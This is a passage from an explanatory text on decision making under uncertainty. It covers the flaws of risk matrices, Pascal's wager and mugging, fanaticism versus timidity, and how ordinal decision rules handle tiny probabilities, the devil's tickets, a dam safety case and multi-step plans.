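- **Consistent colouring:** Hazards with equal expected losses get the same colour, as far as possible. Perfect agreement is impossible because hazards with equal expected losses lie on a curve, while the borders between cells are straight. Cox therefore enforces the condition only for red and green.

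Weak consistency alone rules out a red cell that shares an edge with a green one. The curve of equal expected loss through the middle of the shared edge slopes downwards, because probability must fall as severity rises to keep their product constant. Part of the green cell therefore lies above the curve and part of the red cell lies below it, so some green hazards have higher expected losses than some red ones, which violates weak consistency.

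The bottom row and the left column cannot contain a red cell, because every cell there includes hazards with an expected loss close to zero, which is lower than that of some hazards in the green corner. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

Together, the three conditions require the whole left column and bottom row to be green, and they allow no red in the second column or the second row from the bottom. For a 3×3 matrix with equal bands and three colours, only one pattern is left:

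| Probability | Severity 0 to 1/3 | Severity 1/3 to 2/3 | Severity 2/3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 to 1 | green | yellow | red |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | green | yellow | yellow |
| 0 to 1/3 | green | green | green |

A 4×4 matrix also has only one possible colouring, with four red cells in the top right corner. Krisper reports that a 5×5 matrix has two possible colourings.

Even these matrices can rank two hazards in the wrong order of expected loss if one is yellow. For example, a 0.3 probability of the worst possible outcome, with severity 1, is rated green and has an expected loss of 0.3. A 0.4 probability of an outcome with severity 0.4 is rated yellow, although its expected loss is only 0.16.

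The colours therefore establish which of two hazards is riskier only when one is red and the other green. If hazards are spread evenly over the 3×3 matrix, about 12% of pairs (2 × 1/9 × 5/9) have one red and one green hazard. For the 4×4 matrix, the figure is 22%. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs.

Risk matrices in use often fail to meet the conditions. The military matrix has a high-priority cell at its second-lowest frequency and a medium-priority cell at its lowest. Most of the oil and gas papers examined in an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT used matrices with inconsistent colours, and some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

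An organization may depart from Cox's conditions without making a mistake if it rejects their assumption that expected loss is the right measure of risk. For example, it may give rare catastrophes a high priority because it considers one accident with a hundred deaths worse than a hundred accidents with one death each. This defence does not apply to the fuel leaks, where a pound of fuel presumably does about the same harm whichever leak it comes from.

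### Worse than tossing a coin

The most serious problem arises when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain Cox's example of this in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* The example uses a 2×2 matrix that rates a hazard low if its frequency and severity are both graded low, high if both are graded high, and medium otherwise. Each hazard's frequency equals a fixed constant minus its severity.

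Suppose each hazard's severity and frequency add up to 0.75, and the matrix divides both scales at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low and has an expected loss (severity times frequency) of 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is rated medium, but its expected loss is only 0.035. The same reversal occurs for every such pair, because all the low-rated hazards have expected losses above 0.125 and all the medium-rated ones have expected losses below it. Anyone who uses the ratings to choose which hazard in a pair to address first will therefore always choose the one with the smaller expected loss, whereas a random choice would be right half the time.

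If frequency and severity rise together, the same matrix never ranks the smaller of two risks above the larger. But Vatanpour and colleagues expect more severe events to be less frequent in many, if not most, practical uses, because organizations work hardest to make serious accidents rare.

They looked for the problem in twelve infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian frequency data from 1987 to 1996 and their own severity scores, which ranged from 10 to 100,000. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Yet no infection that the matrix rated low had a higher calculated risk than one it rated medium. For example, it rated Epstein–Barr virus medium, with a calculated risk of 90, and TT virus low, with a risk of 3.

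The researchers produced a reversal only by fitting a curve to the data and generating hazards for the empty middle of the matrix. The matrix rated two of these hazards medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, but still rated TT virus low, even though the fitted curve gave it a risk of 10. A reversal is therefore possible with realistic frequencies, but no pair of actual infections showed one.

In the real data, bacterial contamination and TT virus tie at a rating of low, although the risk from TT virus is more than a thousand times as large. Bacterial contamination has a frequency of 0.000026 and a severity of 100, for a risk of 0.0026. TT virus has a frequency of 0.3 and a severity of 10, for a risk of 3. The ratio between the risks depends on the severity scores, which are judgments, but the frequencies alone differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

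### How people read a matrix

Cox's results assume that people read the matrix correctly. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested this assumption in two randomized experiments with 2,699 members of the British public (*How People Understand Risk Matrices*, 2021). They modelled their matrices on the UK's National Risk Register, in which each grade of likelihood is five times as high as the one below.

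In the first experiment, some participants saw two flood risks in a standard matrix and others read about them in a short paragraph. They then answered 18 questions about how the risks compared and how safety measures would change them. The matrix group averaged 7.60 correct answers and the text group 7.21, but the difference was not significant. Participants who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right did slightly better than the text group.

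The second experiment changed the labels on the scales. Participants who saw the grades numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 averaged 7.61 correct answers, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.39. Both groups were told that each step meant a fivefold increase. The labels 1 to 5 behave like logarithms, and people apparently forget to convert them back. The labels 1 to 625 also helped participants who read plain text, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the numbers rather than the grid.

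Colour causes a different problem. Researchers at Cambridge's Winton Centre found that people favoured safety measures that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. In the 3×3 matrix above, reducing the probability of a hazard with severity 0.9 from 0.34 to 0.33 turns it from yellow to green but lowers its expected loss by only 0.009. A further reduction to 0.03 lowers the expected loss by 0.27 without changing the colour. The researchers recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

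In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025) asked healthcare workers to assess the same scenarios twice, once with a standard matrix and once with a graph that let them mark a range for both likelihood and severity. The two methods gave systematically different results, especially for probabilities. The ratings therefore depend partly on the method used, but this difference does not establish which method leads to better decisions.

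### Why organizations keep using them

Defenders of matrices usually say that they are quick and easy to use and help people discuss which risks matter. Vatanpour and colleagues accept this and advise against abandoning the method, provided that the results inform decisions rather than dictate them. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, is less convinced that these discussions help, and suggests spending less time debating whether a likelihood is a 3 or a 4 and more time working out how accidents could happen and whether the controls would work.

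Supporters also argue that there are often no reliable numbers to use. Wall (2011) replies in *The Trouble with Risk Matrices* that the grades are subjective assessments with the usual weaknesses. The supporters' argument is weakest where the grades have numerical definitions, because anyone who calls an accident "remote" on the maritime scale has already estimated its frequency to within a power of ten. Krisper recommends asking people for ranges of frequency and loss, then simulating many possible results from them. This also relies on judgment, but it keeps the uncertainty visible.

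Current guidance still supports matrices. *Risk management* (IEC, 2019), the latest revision of the international standard on risk assessment techniques, includes consequence/likelihood matrices among the many methods it helps organizations choose from. *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), presents the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first and which to set aside for now.

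Screening hazards one at a time can miss their combined effect. According to the ISO standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, no particular number of low risks adds up to a medium one. The owner of the machine with many parts had the same difficulty with ranks. Logarithmic scores allow risks to be combined, but someone has to convert the scores back into expected losses and add them. Ten accidents that each score 7 on the maritime scale have the same total expected loss as one that scores 8.

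Germany and IACS would let analysts skip the ranking if every relevant hazard goes on to a fuller risk analysis. They also want analysts to pay special attention to catastrophes too rare to appear in historical data, and not to discard them for their low frequency. Under their formulas, a short severity scale can understate the risk of such an event. An accident that kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 ship-years scores 1 + 6 = 7, the same as a single death once in 100 ship-years. If the severity scale stops at 4, as it does in the example table, the catastrophe scores only 5 and appears to carry a hundredth of the risk of the single death.

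## Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugger: tiny chances of enormous outcomes

A severity scale that stops too low can give a disaster the same rating as a lesser harm. But if the scale has no upper limit, one remote possibility can outweigh everything else a person cares about. The thought experiments of Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugger show how this happens under expected utility. They also seem to support ordinal approaches, which don't multiply huge values by tiny probabilities.

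### The wager and the mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should wager for God, roughly by taking steps towards belief, even if they cannot tell whether God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* presents the main argument as a table, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite utilities:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
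| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If God exists with probability p, wagering for God has expected utility ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p), where f₁ is the finite utility of wagering for God if God does not exist. This sum is infinite for any p above 0, while wagering against God has a finite expected utility. A person who maximizes expected utility should therefore wager for God, however small p is.

The mugger's argument works with finite amounts. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day. He assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶, to the mugger having magic powers and keeping any promise, however extravagant. The mugger then offers 10¹⁸ extra happy days. Pascal counts every happy day equally, so the expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days. This is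 more than the wallet is worth to him, so he hands it over.

More generally, suppose the mugger asks for 5 units of utility and promises 10ᵏ in return, and the person assigns probability 10⁻ʲ to the mugger delivering. Agreeing changes expected utility by 10ᵏ⁻ʲ − 5. If k and j are whole numbers, agreeing is better than refusing exactly when k exceeds j.

Much therefore depends on whether j grows with k. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning 100 livres but a much lower chance of returning 20,000, because he doubts the mugger has that much money. Someone whose j always keeps up with k will refuse every offer. If Pascal makes a mistake, it is using a single probability for all promises, which fixes j and lets the mugger choose k.

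The mugger's offer is also easy to dismiss because it relies on magic powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger instead appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

### Continuity and infinite utility

Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, if a person prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. The mugging is consistent with this axiom, because a 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ chance of winning 10¹⁸ units, and otherwise nothing, is exactly as good as a guaranteed 5 units.

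Bartha (2007) explains in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* that an infinite prize violates the continuity axiom. Let the three outcomes have utilities ∞, 1 and 0. A gamble between the best and worst outcomes has infinite expected utility if there is any positive chance of the best, and expected utility 0 if there is none, so no such gamble is worth exactly 1. The philosopher Edward McClennen saw that this undercuts the wager, because the usual justification for maximizing expected utility is a theorem that assumes continuity, which Pascal's table violates.

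In the table, a higher chance of salvation is also no better than a lower one, because a 99.9999% chance and a 0.0001% chance both have infinite expected utility. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek use this to argue that Pascal's conclusion does not follow even from his own premises. Someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads has an expected utility of ½ × ∞ = ∞, the same as someone who wagers outright. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a hamburger also has infinite expected utility, provided there is some chance that they will end up wagering for God anyway.

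Bradley Monton replies that a person whose coin lands tails faces the original choice again and should toss again. Repeated tosses of a fair coin will eventually produce heads with probability 1. But repeating the gamble does not work for every mixed strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that someone who wagers for God only on rolling a 1, first with a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one and so on, has only an even chance of ever doing so.

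### Capping what a remote chance can contribute

The possibilistic criteria limit how much a remote state can affect an act's score. To apply them to the mugging, we can use the six-step scale from the omelette, with these grades of possibility:

| Probability | Possibility |
|---|---|
| at least 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.01 up to 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.001 up to 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.0001 up to 0.001 | 3 |
| smaller, but above 0 | 2 |
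| 0 | 1 |

With j = 16, an honest mugger has possibility 2 and a lying one has possibility 6. Suppose losing 5 units has grade 3, keeping them has grade 4 and the promised fortune has grade 6. The scores are:

| | Pessimistic score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | min{max(1, 3), max(5, 6)} = 3 | max{min(6, 3), min(2, 6)} = 3 |
| Refuse | min{max(1, 4), max(5, 4)} = 4 | max{min(6, 4), min(2, 4)} = 4 |

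Both the pessimist and the optimist refuse. A larger promise makes no difference, because the fortune already has the top grade and can contribute no more than 2 to the optimistic score. Threats also fail. If refusing might lead to a disaster of grade 1, but only in a state with possibility 2, it cannot lower the pessimistic score below 5.

The cap depends only on plausibility, so it can also fail to block bad offers. The optimist pays once the mugger's honesty has possibility 5, which requires a probability of only 0.01. If 20 units has grade 5, the optimist pays even for a promise of 20 units, although the expected gain is then 0.2 for a price of 5.

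Pascal started from the claim that reason cannot decide whether God exists. A person that ignorant gives both states possibility 6. Suppose wagering for God leads to salvation (6) or to some loss of worldly pleasure (3), while wagering against leads to misery (1) or to an ordinary life (4). Both the optimist and the pessimist should then wager for God, the optimist by 6 to 4 and the pessimist by 3 to 1. This version of the wager needs neither probabilities nor infinite utility, but it is vulnerable to the objection that there are many possible gods. If a god who punishes wagerers and rewards everyone else would be no more surprising than Pascal's God, each act can lead to either the best or the worst consequence, and the two acts tie under both criteria.

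The cap also relies on a judgment that the mugger can challenge. An optimist whose best possible consequence is 10¹⁸ happy days must decide whether a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of it is better than keeping 5 units, just as the cook compared a bet on a fresh egg with a guaranteed meal. If the chance is better, the mugger's honesty belongs above grade 4 and the optimist pays. The table of grades above assumes that it is not better.

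### Ranking utilities as well

Pearl's theory in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* has no cap, because it ranks utilities as well as beliefs. With base one tenth, a utility rank of i stands for a gain of about 10ⁱ, and −i stands for a loss of that size. An act's value comes from two numbers:

- n⁺ is the largest result of subtracting a gain's rank of disbelief from its utility rank, or 0 if no result is positive.
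- n⁻ is the corresponding number for losses.

The value is n⁺ − n⁻, unless the two numbers are equal and above 0. Pearl calls such an act ambiguous.

In the mugging, the promised gain has utility rank k and rank of disbelief j. With k = 18 and j = 16, n⁺ is 2. A loss of 5 units has rank 0, so n⁻ is 0. Paying has value 2 and refusing has value 0, so the person should pay. Whenever k exceeds j, the person should pay under both this theory and expected utility. If k does not exceed j, expected utility gives a reason to refuse, but this theory does not, because both acts have value 0.

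Suppose the mugger asks for 50 units instead. The loss now has rank 1, so with k = 17 and j = 16 the act is ambiguous. Promises of 1 × 10¹⁷ and 9 × 10¹⁷ both have rank 17, but their expected gains are 10 and 90, so only the second justifies paying 50.

According to *An Order of Magnitude Calculus* (2013), Pearl cannot have intended the formula as printed, and his utility scale is so coarse that it sometimes leads to needlessly weak conclusions. The subtraction gives an even chance of gaining 1,000 or losing 100 a value of 3 − 2 = 1, which is oddly less than the value of a guaranteed 100, even though the gamble's expected utility is 450. This problem does not affect the original mugging, where n⁻ is 0.

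Giang and Shenoy's rank-based utilities give the same result for the mugger. If the promised fortune is the best outcome and losing 5 units is the worst, then on a scale from 0 to 1, keeping the 5 units is worth roughly 10⁻ᵏ and paying is worth roughly 10⁻ʲ, so paying is better when j is smaller than k.

### Letting the improbable break ties

A different approach keeps numerical probabilities but arranges them in levels. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991), a person has an ordered list of probability distributions. The person compares acts by expected utility under the first distribution and uses each later one only to break ties left by those before it.

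Their example is a die that might land on a face or, infinitely less probably, on an edge. The first distribution gives each of the 6 faces probability 1/6, and the second gives each of the 12 edges probability 1/12. One bet pays $v if the die lands on face 1, while another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. The first bet is better if v is above 1, and the second is better if v is below 1. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie under the first distribution, and the second bet is better because only it pays on an edge. No value of v makes the two bets equally good, so continuity fails. Blume and colleagues replace it with a weaker axiom that applies only to acts that differ in a single state.

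If the mugger's honesty appears only in the second distribution, paying loses 5 units at the first level, and no promised reward can offset that loss. If the mugger asks for nothing, the acts tie at the first level and accepting is better at the second. The theory therefore satisfies strict dominance, whereas the possibilistic criteria would leave accepting and refusing a free offer tied.

The protection depends entirely on which distribution the person puts the possibility that the mugger is honest in. A probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is an ordinary positive number, so it belongs in the first distribution, where the theory agrees with expected utility and the person pays. To refuse every promise, the person has to regard honesty as infinitely less likely than lying.

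Levels of value have the opposite effect from levels of probability. Hájek considers a version of the wager in which each outcome has an earthly value and a heavenly value, and the heavenly one takes priority. Any increase in the chance of salvation, however small, then outweighs any earthly gain.

### Comparing values with each other

Bartha also keeps ordinary probabilities but replaces the utility of a single outcome with a comparison. The relative utility of A to B measures how good A is as a multiple of B, starting from a base point Z that is no better than either. For finite utilities this is

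U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) ÷ (u(B) − u(Z)).

The relative utility of A compared with B, measured from a baseline Z, is infinite if every gamble between A and Z, however small the chance of A, is at least as good as B. Bartha proves that relative utilities exist even without the continuity axiom, as long as preferences satisfy the other axioms. A gamble's relative utility is still the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' relative utilities.

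Relative to salvation, salvation has utility 1 and the other three outcomes in Pascal's table have utility 0. If God exists with probability q, wagering outright is worth q and wagering on the toss of a fair coin is worth q/2. Wagering outright is therefore better than any mixed strategy. This answers Duff and Hájek's objection. The differences among the three worldly outcomes disappear in this comparison, but they reappear when utility is measured relative to one of them instead of salvation.

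The theory offers a consistent way to represent a person who assigns infinite relative utility to salvation, but it does not give anyone a reason to adopt Pascal's preferences. Bartha acknowledges that such a person already prefers any chance of salvation to any worldly prize.

Against the mugger it offers no protection. With the loss of 5 units as the base point and k = 18, paying has a utility of 10⁻¹⁶ relative to the fortune and refusing has 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The results for two promises, with j = 16 in both cases, are:

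| Approach | k = 14 | k = 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with no upper limit | refuse | pay |
| Possibilistic criteria | refuse | refuse |
| Pearl's ranks | no recommendation | pay |
| Lexicographic probabilities, honesty at the second level | refuse | refuse |
| Relative utilities | refuse | pay |

Decision methods that use ordinal grades can therefore still be vulnerable to the mugger. The possibilistic criteria are not, because their value scale has a maximum and a remote state can shift an act's value only slightly along it. Pearl's theory is vulnerable because utility ranks have no upper limit and each rank of utility cancels exactly one rank of disbelief.

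### Limiting utility, ignoring small chances or paying

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility. One response is to put an upper limit on utility. If nothing can be worth more than 10¹² units, a promise with a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being kept has an expected gain of at most 0.0001, and the person keeps the 5 units. The person would still accept some long shots, such as giving up 5 units for a 10⁻¹¹ probability of an outcome close to the limit.

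Another response is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and Nicholas Smith (2014) and Monton (2019) have defended versions of it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that it fails when every outcome is improbable. Ten more years of happy life could unfold in countless slightly different ways. If each way counts as a separate outcome, all of them may fall below the threshold, and the rule would then assign no value to an even chance of those ten years. A similar problem arose with individual tickets in the lottery.

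Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, called tail discounting. A person orders an act's outcomes from worst to best, rather than judging each one separately. They then set aside the extreme outcomes at each end whose combined probability is below the threshold, using them only to break ties. As a result, they set aside the mugger's fortune but still count the ten happy years.

In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, either brings back the verdicts it was meant to avoid or produces cyclic preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not avoid this dilemma.

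The remaining response is to pay the mugger. Hayden Wilkinson defended this view, usually called fanaticism, in 2022. It is less eccentric than its name suggests, since people often make sacrifices that will probably achieve nothing. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes Kayla, whose cough is almost certainly an allergy, but who misses her mother's birthday because of the small chance that she would give her grandfather COVID-19. Few people would call her a fanatic, so defenders and critics mainly disagree about how far such reasoning extends.

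### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas show that every response has an unwelcome consequence. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 happy years with probability 0.999. He then offers further exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, you hold a ticket that gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with probability below 10⁻²¹, and you die that night.

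The general argument runs as follows:

1. Take any good outcome that is certain.
2. Suppose a large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for a slight drop in its probability.
3. Then there is a series of prospects, each better than the one before, in which the probability drops slightly at every step. A finite number of steps can bring it down to any positive level.
4. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the certain outcome.
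5. So for any certain good and any positive probability, however tiny, there is some finite payoff that makes the long shot better.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies the conclusion and timid if it denies the second step. A theory that is neither must give up transitivity. Expected utility theory is timid if utility has an upper limit and reckless if it does not.

A timid theory can rank options strangely even when the odds are 50-50. Suppose utility has a limit and 10¹⁰ happy years would bring you very close to it. You can choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra happy years add almost nothing to utility, so the extra second of misery can make the 10⁸⁰-year bet worse.

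Tail discounting avoids this result but behaves oddly near its threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is never better than creating a single good life with a probability just above it. Tail discounting also doesn't rule out long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001, then for any certain payoff, a 0.000011 chance of some large enough payoff is still better.

Another argument against timidity starts with a rescue plan that saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.1. Suppose a timid theory implies that no plan with only a 0.099 probability of saving anyone is better, however many lives it would save. Now change the original plan so that, when it succeeds, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This seems clearly better. Each further change multiplies the first number of lives by ten and reduces the second by one, which again seems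 better. After 1,000 changes, the plan saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 0.099 and nobody otherwise. If each change is an improvement, then by transitivity the final plan is better than the original, which the timid theory denies.

Recklessness also has problems. It implies that for any payoff x₀, there is a payoff x₁ so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for certain. There is then an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble that yields x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4 and so on is better than every one of its possible outcomes, so whatever you won, you would rather give it back and play again.

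Recklessness about finite payoffs also leads to Pascal's wager. If a tiny chance of some finite payoff is better than a guaranteed good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilization that is almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If its members were reckless, they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building a utopia.

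Even a person who finds timidity more plausible may end up with reckless preferences. Suppose they give some credence to a reckless theory of value and use expected utility for their uncertainty about which theory is true. Under modest assumptions, their own utility function is then a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of these has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so their preferences are reckless as well. Beckstead and Thomas think this result could equally count against using expected utility for uncertainty about values.

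### Distant galaxies

One of Beckstead and Thomas's arguments against timidity concerns lives that nobody can affect. Compare a prospect X, which creates N happy lives with probability p, with a prospect Y, which creates far fewer lives, n, with a much smaller probability q. X is plainly better. But suppose n happy lives will also exist in a distant galaxy in exactly the states where X would succeed:

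| Total lives | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plus the distant lives | N + n | 0 | 0 |
| Y plus the distant lives | n | n | 0 |

The choice is now between a very large number with probability p and a smaller number with the slightly higher probability p + q. On any timid theory, the first option is sometimes not better, so the ranking of X and Y depends on what happens in a galaxy that neither can influence.

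Russell traces the force of this argument to separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Separability leads to fanaticism if a much higher chance of many more lives is always better. Russell shows that separability, though it sounds obvious, conflicts with stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some.

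In the lottery W, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and 2ⁿ happy lives result if this takes n tosses. Two other lotteries, X and Y, also depend on a separate bonus coin. The number of lives in each case is:

| | Bonus heads; n = 1, 2, 3, … | Bonus tails; n = 1, 2, 3, … |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 4, 8, … |
| X | 1, 1, 1, … | 3, 7, 15, … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15, … | 1, 1, 1, … |
| X + Y | 4, 8, 16, … | 4, 8, 16, … |

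X and Y each yield 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8 and so on. W yields one more life at each of these probabilities, so it is better than either by stochastic dominance. Separability then implies that W here and a copy of W in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there, even though both pairs yield the same total number of lives in every state.

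Russell concludes that either separability is false or the number of happy lives is not all that matters. This removes the most natural justification for the galaxy argument, though Russell adds that weaker versions of separability can still support fanaticism when combined with other assumptions. Wilkinson also argues for fanaticism from a reflection principle, which connects a person's present preferences to those they would have after learning more, and Russell finds the same pattern there. Russell's reply therefore makes timidity somewhat easier to accept but does not refute fanaticism, and Russell leaves the question open.

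Stochastic dominance may also be enough by itself. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) considers a theory that requires a person to choose one act over another only when it stochastically dominates the other. Many ordinary gambles with higher expected value fail this test when considered alone, but Tarsney shows that they can pass if people are sufficiently uncertain about how much value the world contains apart from their choice. Gambles that depend on a small enough chance of an extreme payoff fail even then, so a person could insure a house and still refuse the mugger. The theory permits both options whenever neither dominates, so it provides less guidance.

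### Ordinal rules and the devil

Different ordinal rules end up in different parts of the trilemma when applied to the devil's tickets. Suppose one happy year has grade 4, ten years grade 5, a thousand years or more grade 6, and immediate death grade 1. The first exchange carries a 0.001 chance of death, and death at that chance has possibility 4. This limits the new ticket's pessimistic score to 3, while the certain year scores 4, so the pessimist refuses the exchange however many years the devil offers.

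The optimist accepts at first. At exchange 2,302, the probability that the ticket works drops from 0.10004 to 0.09994 and its possibility drops from 6 to 5, which no number of extra years can make up for. Both criteria are timid, and the optimist's stopping point depends on where the bands of possibility happen to fall.

Decisions based on Pearl's ranks are reckless. The last ticket has utility rank 50,000 and a rank of disbelief of only about 22, so its value is still almost 50,000.

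The likely-dominance rule produces intransitive preferences when applied to the devil's probabilities. Suppose each ticket works only if all the earlier ones would have worked. Each new ticket is then far more likely to do better than the previous one than to do worse, so the person accepts every exchange. But the first ticket does better than the last with probability above 1 − 10⁻²¹, so the person also prefers the first ticket to the last.

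Lexicographic probabilities and relative utilities do not add a fourth option. Every ticket has an ordinary positive probability, so both theories imply that a person with unlimited utilities should make every exchange. A person with lexicographic probabilities could stop exchanging by moving some ticket's success to the second level, but this would be timid, because they would then refuse a slight drop in probability however large the payoff.

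### A dam above a city

A rule that disregards improbable states makes it easy to refuse the mugger, but following it can also mean neglecting a real danger. Suppose a million people live below a dam. Engineers estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will collapse this year and kill them all, and strengthening it would reduce the chance to 1 in 10 million. The same money could build road crossings that are certain to save two lives this year. Strengthening the dam lowers expected deaths from 10 to 0.1, so it saves 9.9 lives in expectation.

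Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 builds the crossings. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) identifies several faults in excluding improbable states, and all of them apply here. The person is indifferent between a small risk of collapse and a much smaller one, and does not care whether a collapse would kill ten people or a million. They would also refuse any bet on a collapse, including disaster insurance at a premium of a single coin.

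The possibilistic criteria also wrongly favour the crossings over strengthening the dam. On the scale used for the mugger, a collapse has possibility 2 whether or not the city strengthens the dam. If a year without a collapse has grade 5 with the crossings and 4 without them, and a collapse has grade 1, the crossings score 5 and strengthening the dam scores 4 under both criteria. The likely-dominance rule favours the crossings too, because they are better in every state where the dam would stand anyway. Lexicographic probabilities also favour the crossings if a collapse appears only at the second level.

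Pearl's ranks, which offered no protection against the mugger, give the right answer here. A million deaths is a loss of rank 6. Without strengthening, the collapse has rank of disbelief 5, so n⁻ is 1 and building the crossings has value −1. With strengthening, the rank of disbelief is 7 and the value is 0. A person with limited utilities can get both cases right, as long as the limits are much larger than the loss of a city but too small for the mugger to exploit.

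Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that it is hard to find a view that dismisses projects aimed at the distant future without also dismissing seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. The dam differs from the mugging in that engineers can estimate its risk from evidence, and the number of people at risk does not grow when someone makes a more extravagant claim. A probability threshold does not reflect either difference.

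It also makes the decision depend on the period the city considers. Over fifty years, the chance of collapse is about 1 in 2,000, which is above the threshold. A council that plans for fifty years at once would strengthen the dam, while one that decides each year separately would never do so.

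## A plan of several steps: breaking the ties that ordinal rules leave

The possibilistic criteria resist the mugger because they disregard most of what happens in remote states. They can also disregard what happens in entirely plausible ones. Suppose a merchant is about to ship a cargo and must sign a contract with one of two buyers. A storm, fog and clear weather are equally plausible. A storm will sink the ship, but otherwise the cargo will arrive. With consequences graded from 1, the worst, to 5, the best, the choice is:

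| | Storm | Fog | Clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous buyer | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Stingy buyer | 1 | 2 | 2 |

None of the three states would be surprising, so the pessimistic criterion scores each act by its worst consequence. Both acts score 1, so the merchant has no reason under this criterion to prefer the generous buyer. Under expected utility, the generous buyer is better as long as fog or clear weather has a positive probability.

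Theorists call this the drowning effect. A shared extreme consequence hides every other difference between two acts, and the resulting tie violates strict dominance. The optimistic criterion has the same problem at the other end of the scale, since it ranks an act with grades 5, 1 and 1 equal to one with grades 5, 4 and 4.

Such ties are common because there are few possible scores. *Relationships between qualitative and quantitative scales for aggregation operations* points out that people can only use a qualitative scale if it has few levels, and that acts then fall into no more classes than there are levels. With five grades and three states, there are 125 possible acts. If all the states are fully plausible, 61 of these acts have the lowest pessimistic score, because each gives the lowest grade in at least one state.

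### Choosing a ship and then a buyer

The problem gets worse when a decision has several steps. Suppose the merchant first chooses a fast or a slow ship, and chooses a buyer only if the ship arrives. Either ship would sink in a storm. The slow one would arrive after prices have fallen, so the generous buyer would then pay a little less. There are four complete plans:

| Plan | Storm | Fog | Clear weather | Pessimistic score |
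|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast ship, generous buyer | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Slow ship, generous buyer | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Fast ship, stingy buyer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Slow ship, stingy buyer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the ship sails, all four plans are equally good by the pessimistic criterion. Once it has arrived, the storm is no longer possible and the merchant strictly prefers the generous buyer. A plan can therefore be optimal at the start yet include a choice the merchant will later reject. This cannot happen under expected utility at any decision the merchant has a positive probability of reaching.

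Backward induction settles the last decisions first. The merchant works out that the generous buyer is the better choice on arrival, then compares the two ships on that assumption. This eliminates the stingy buyer, but the ships still tie at 1.

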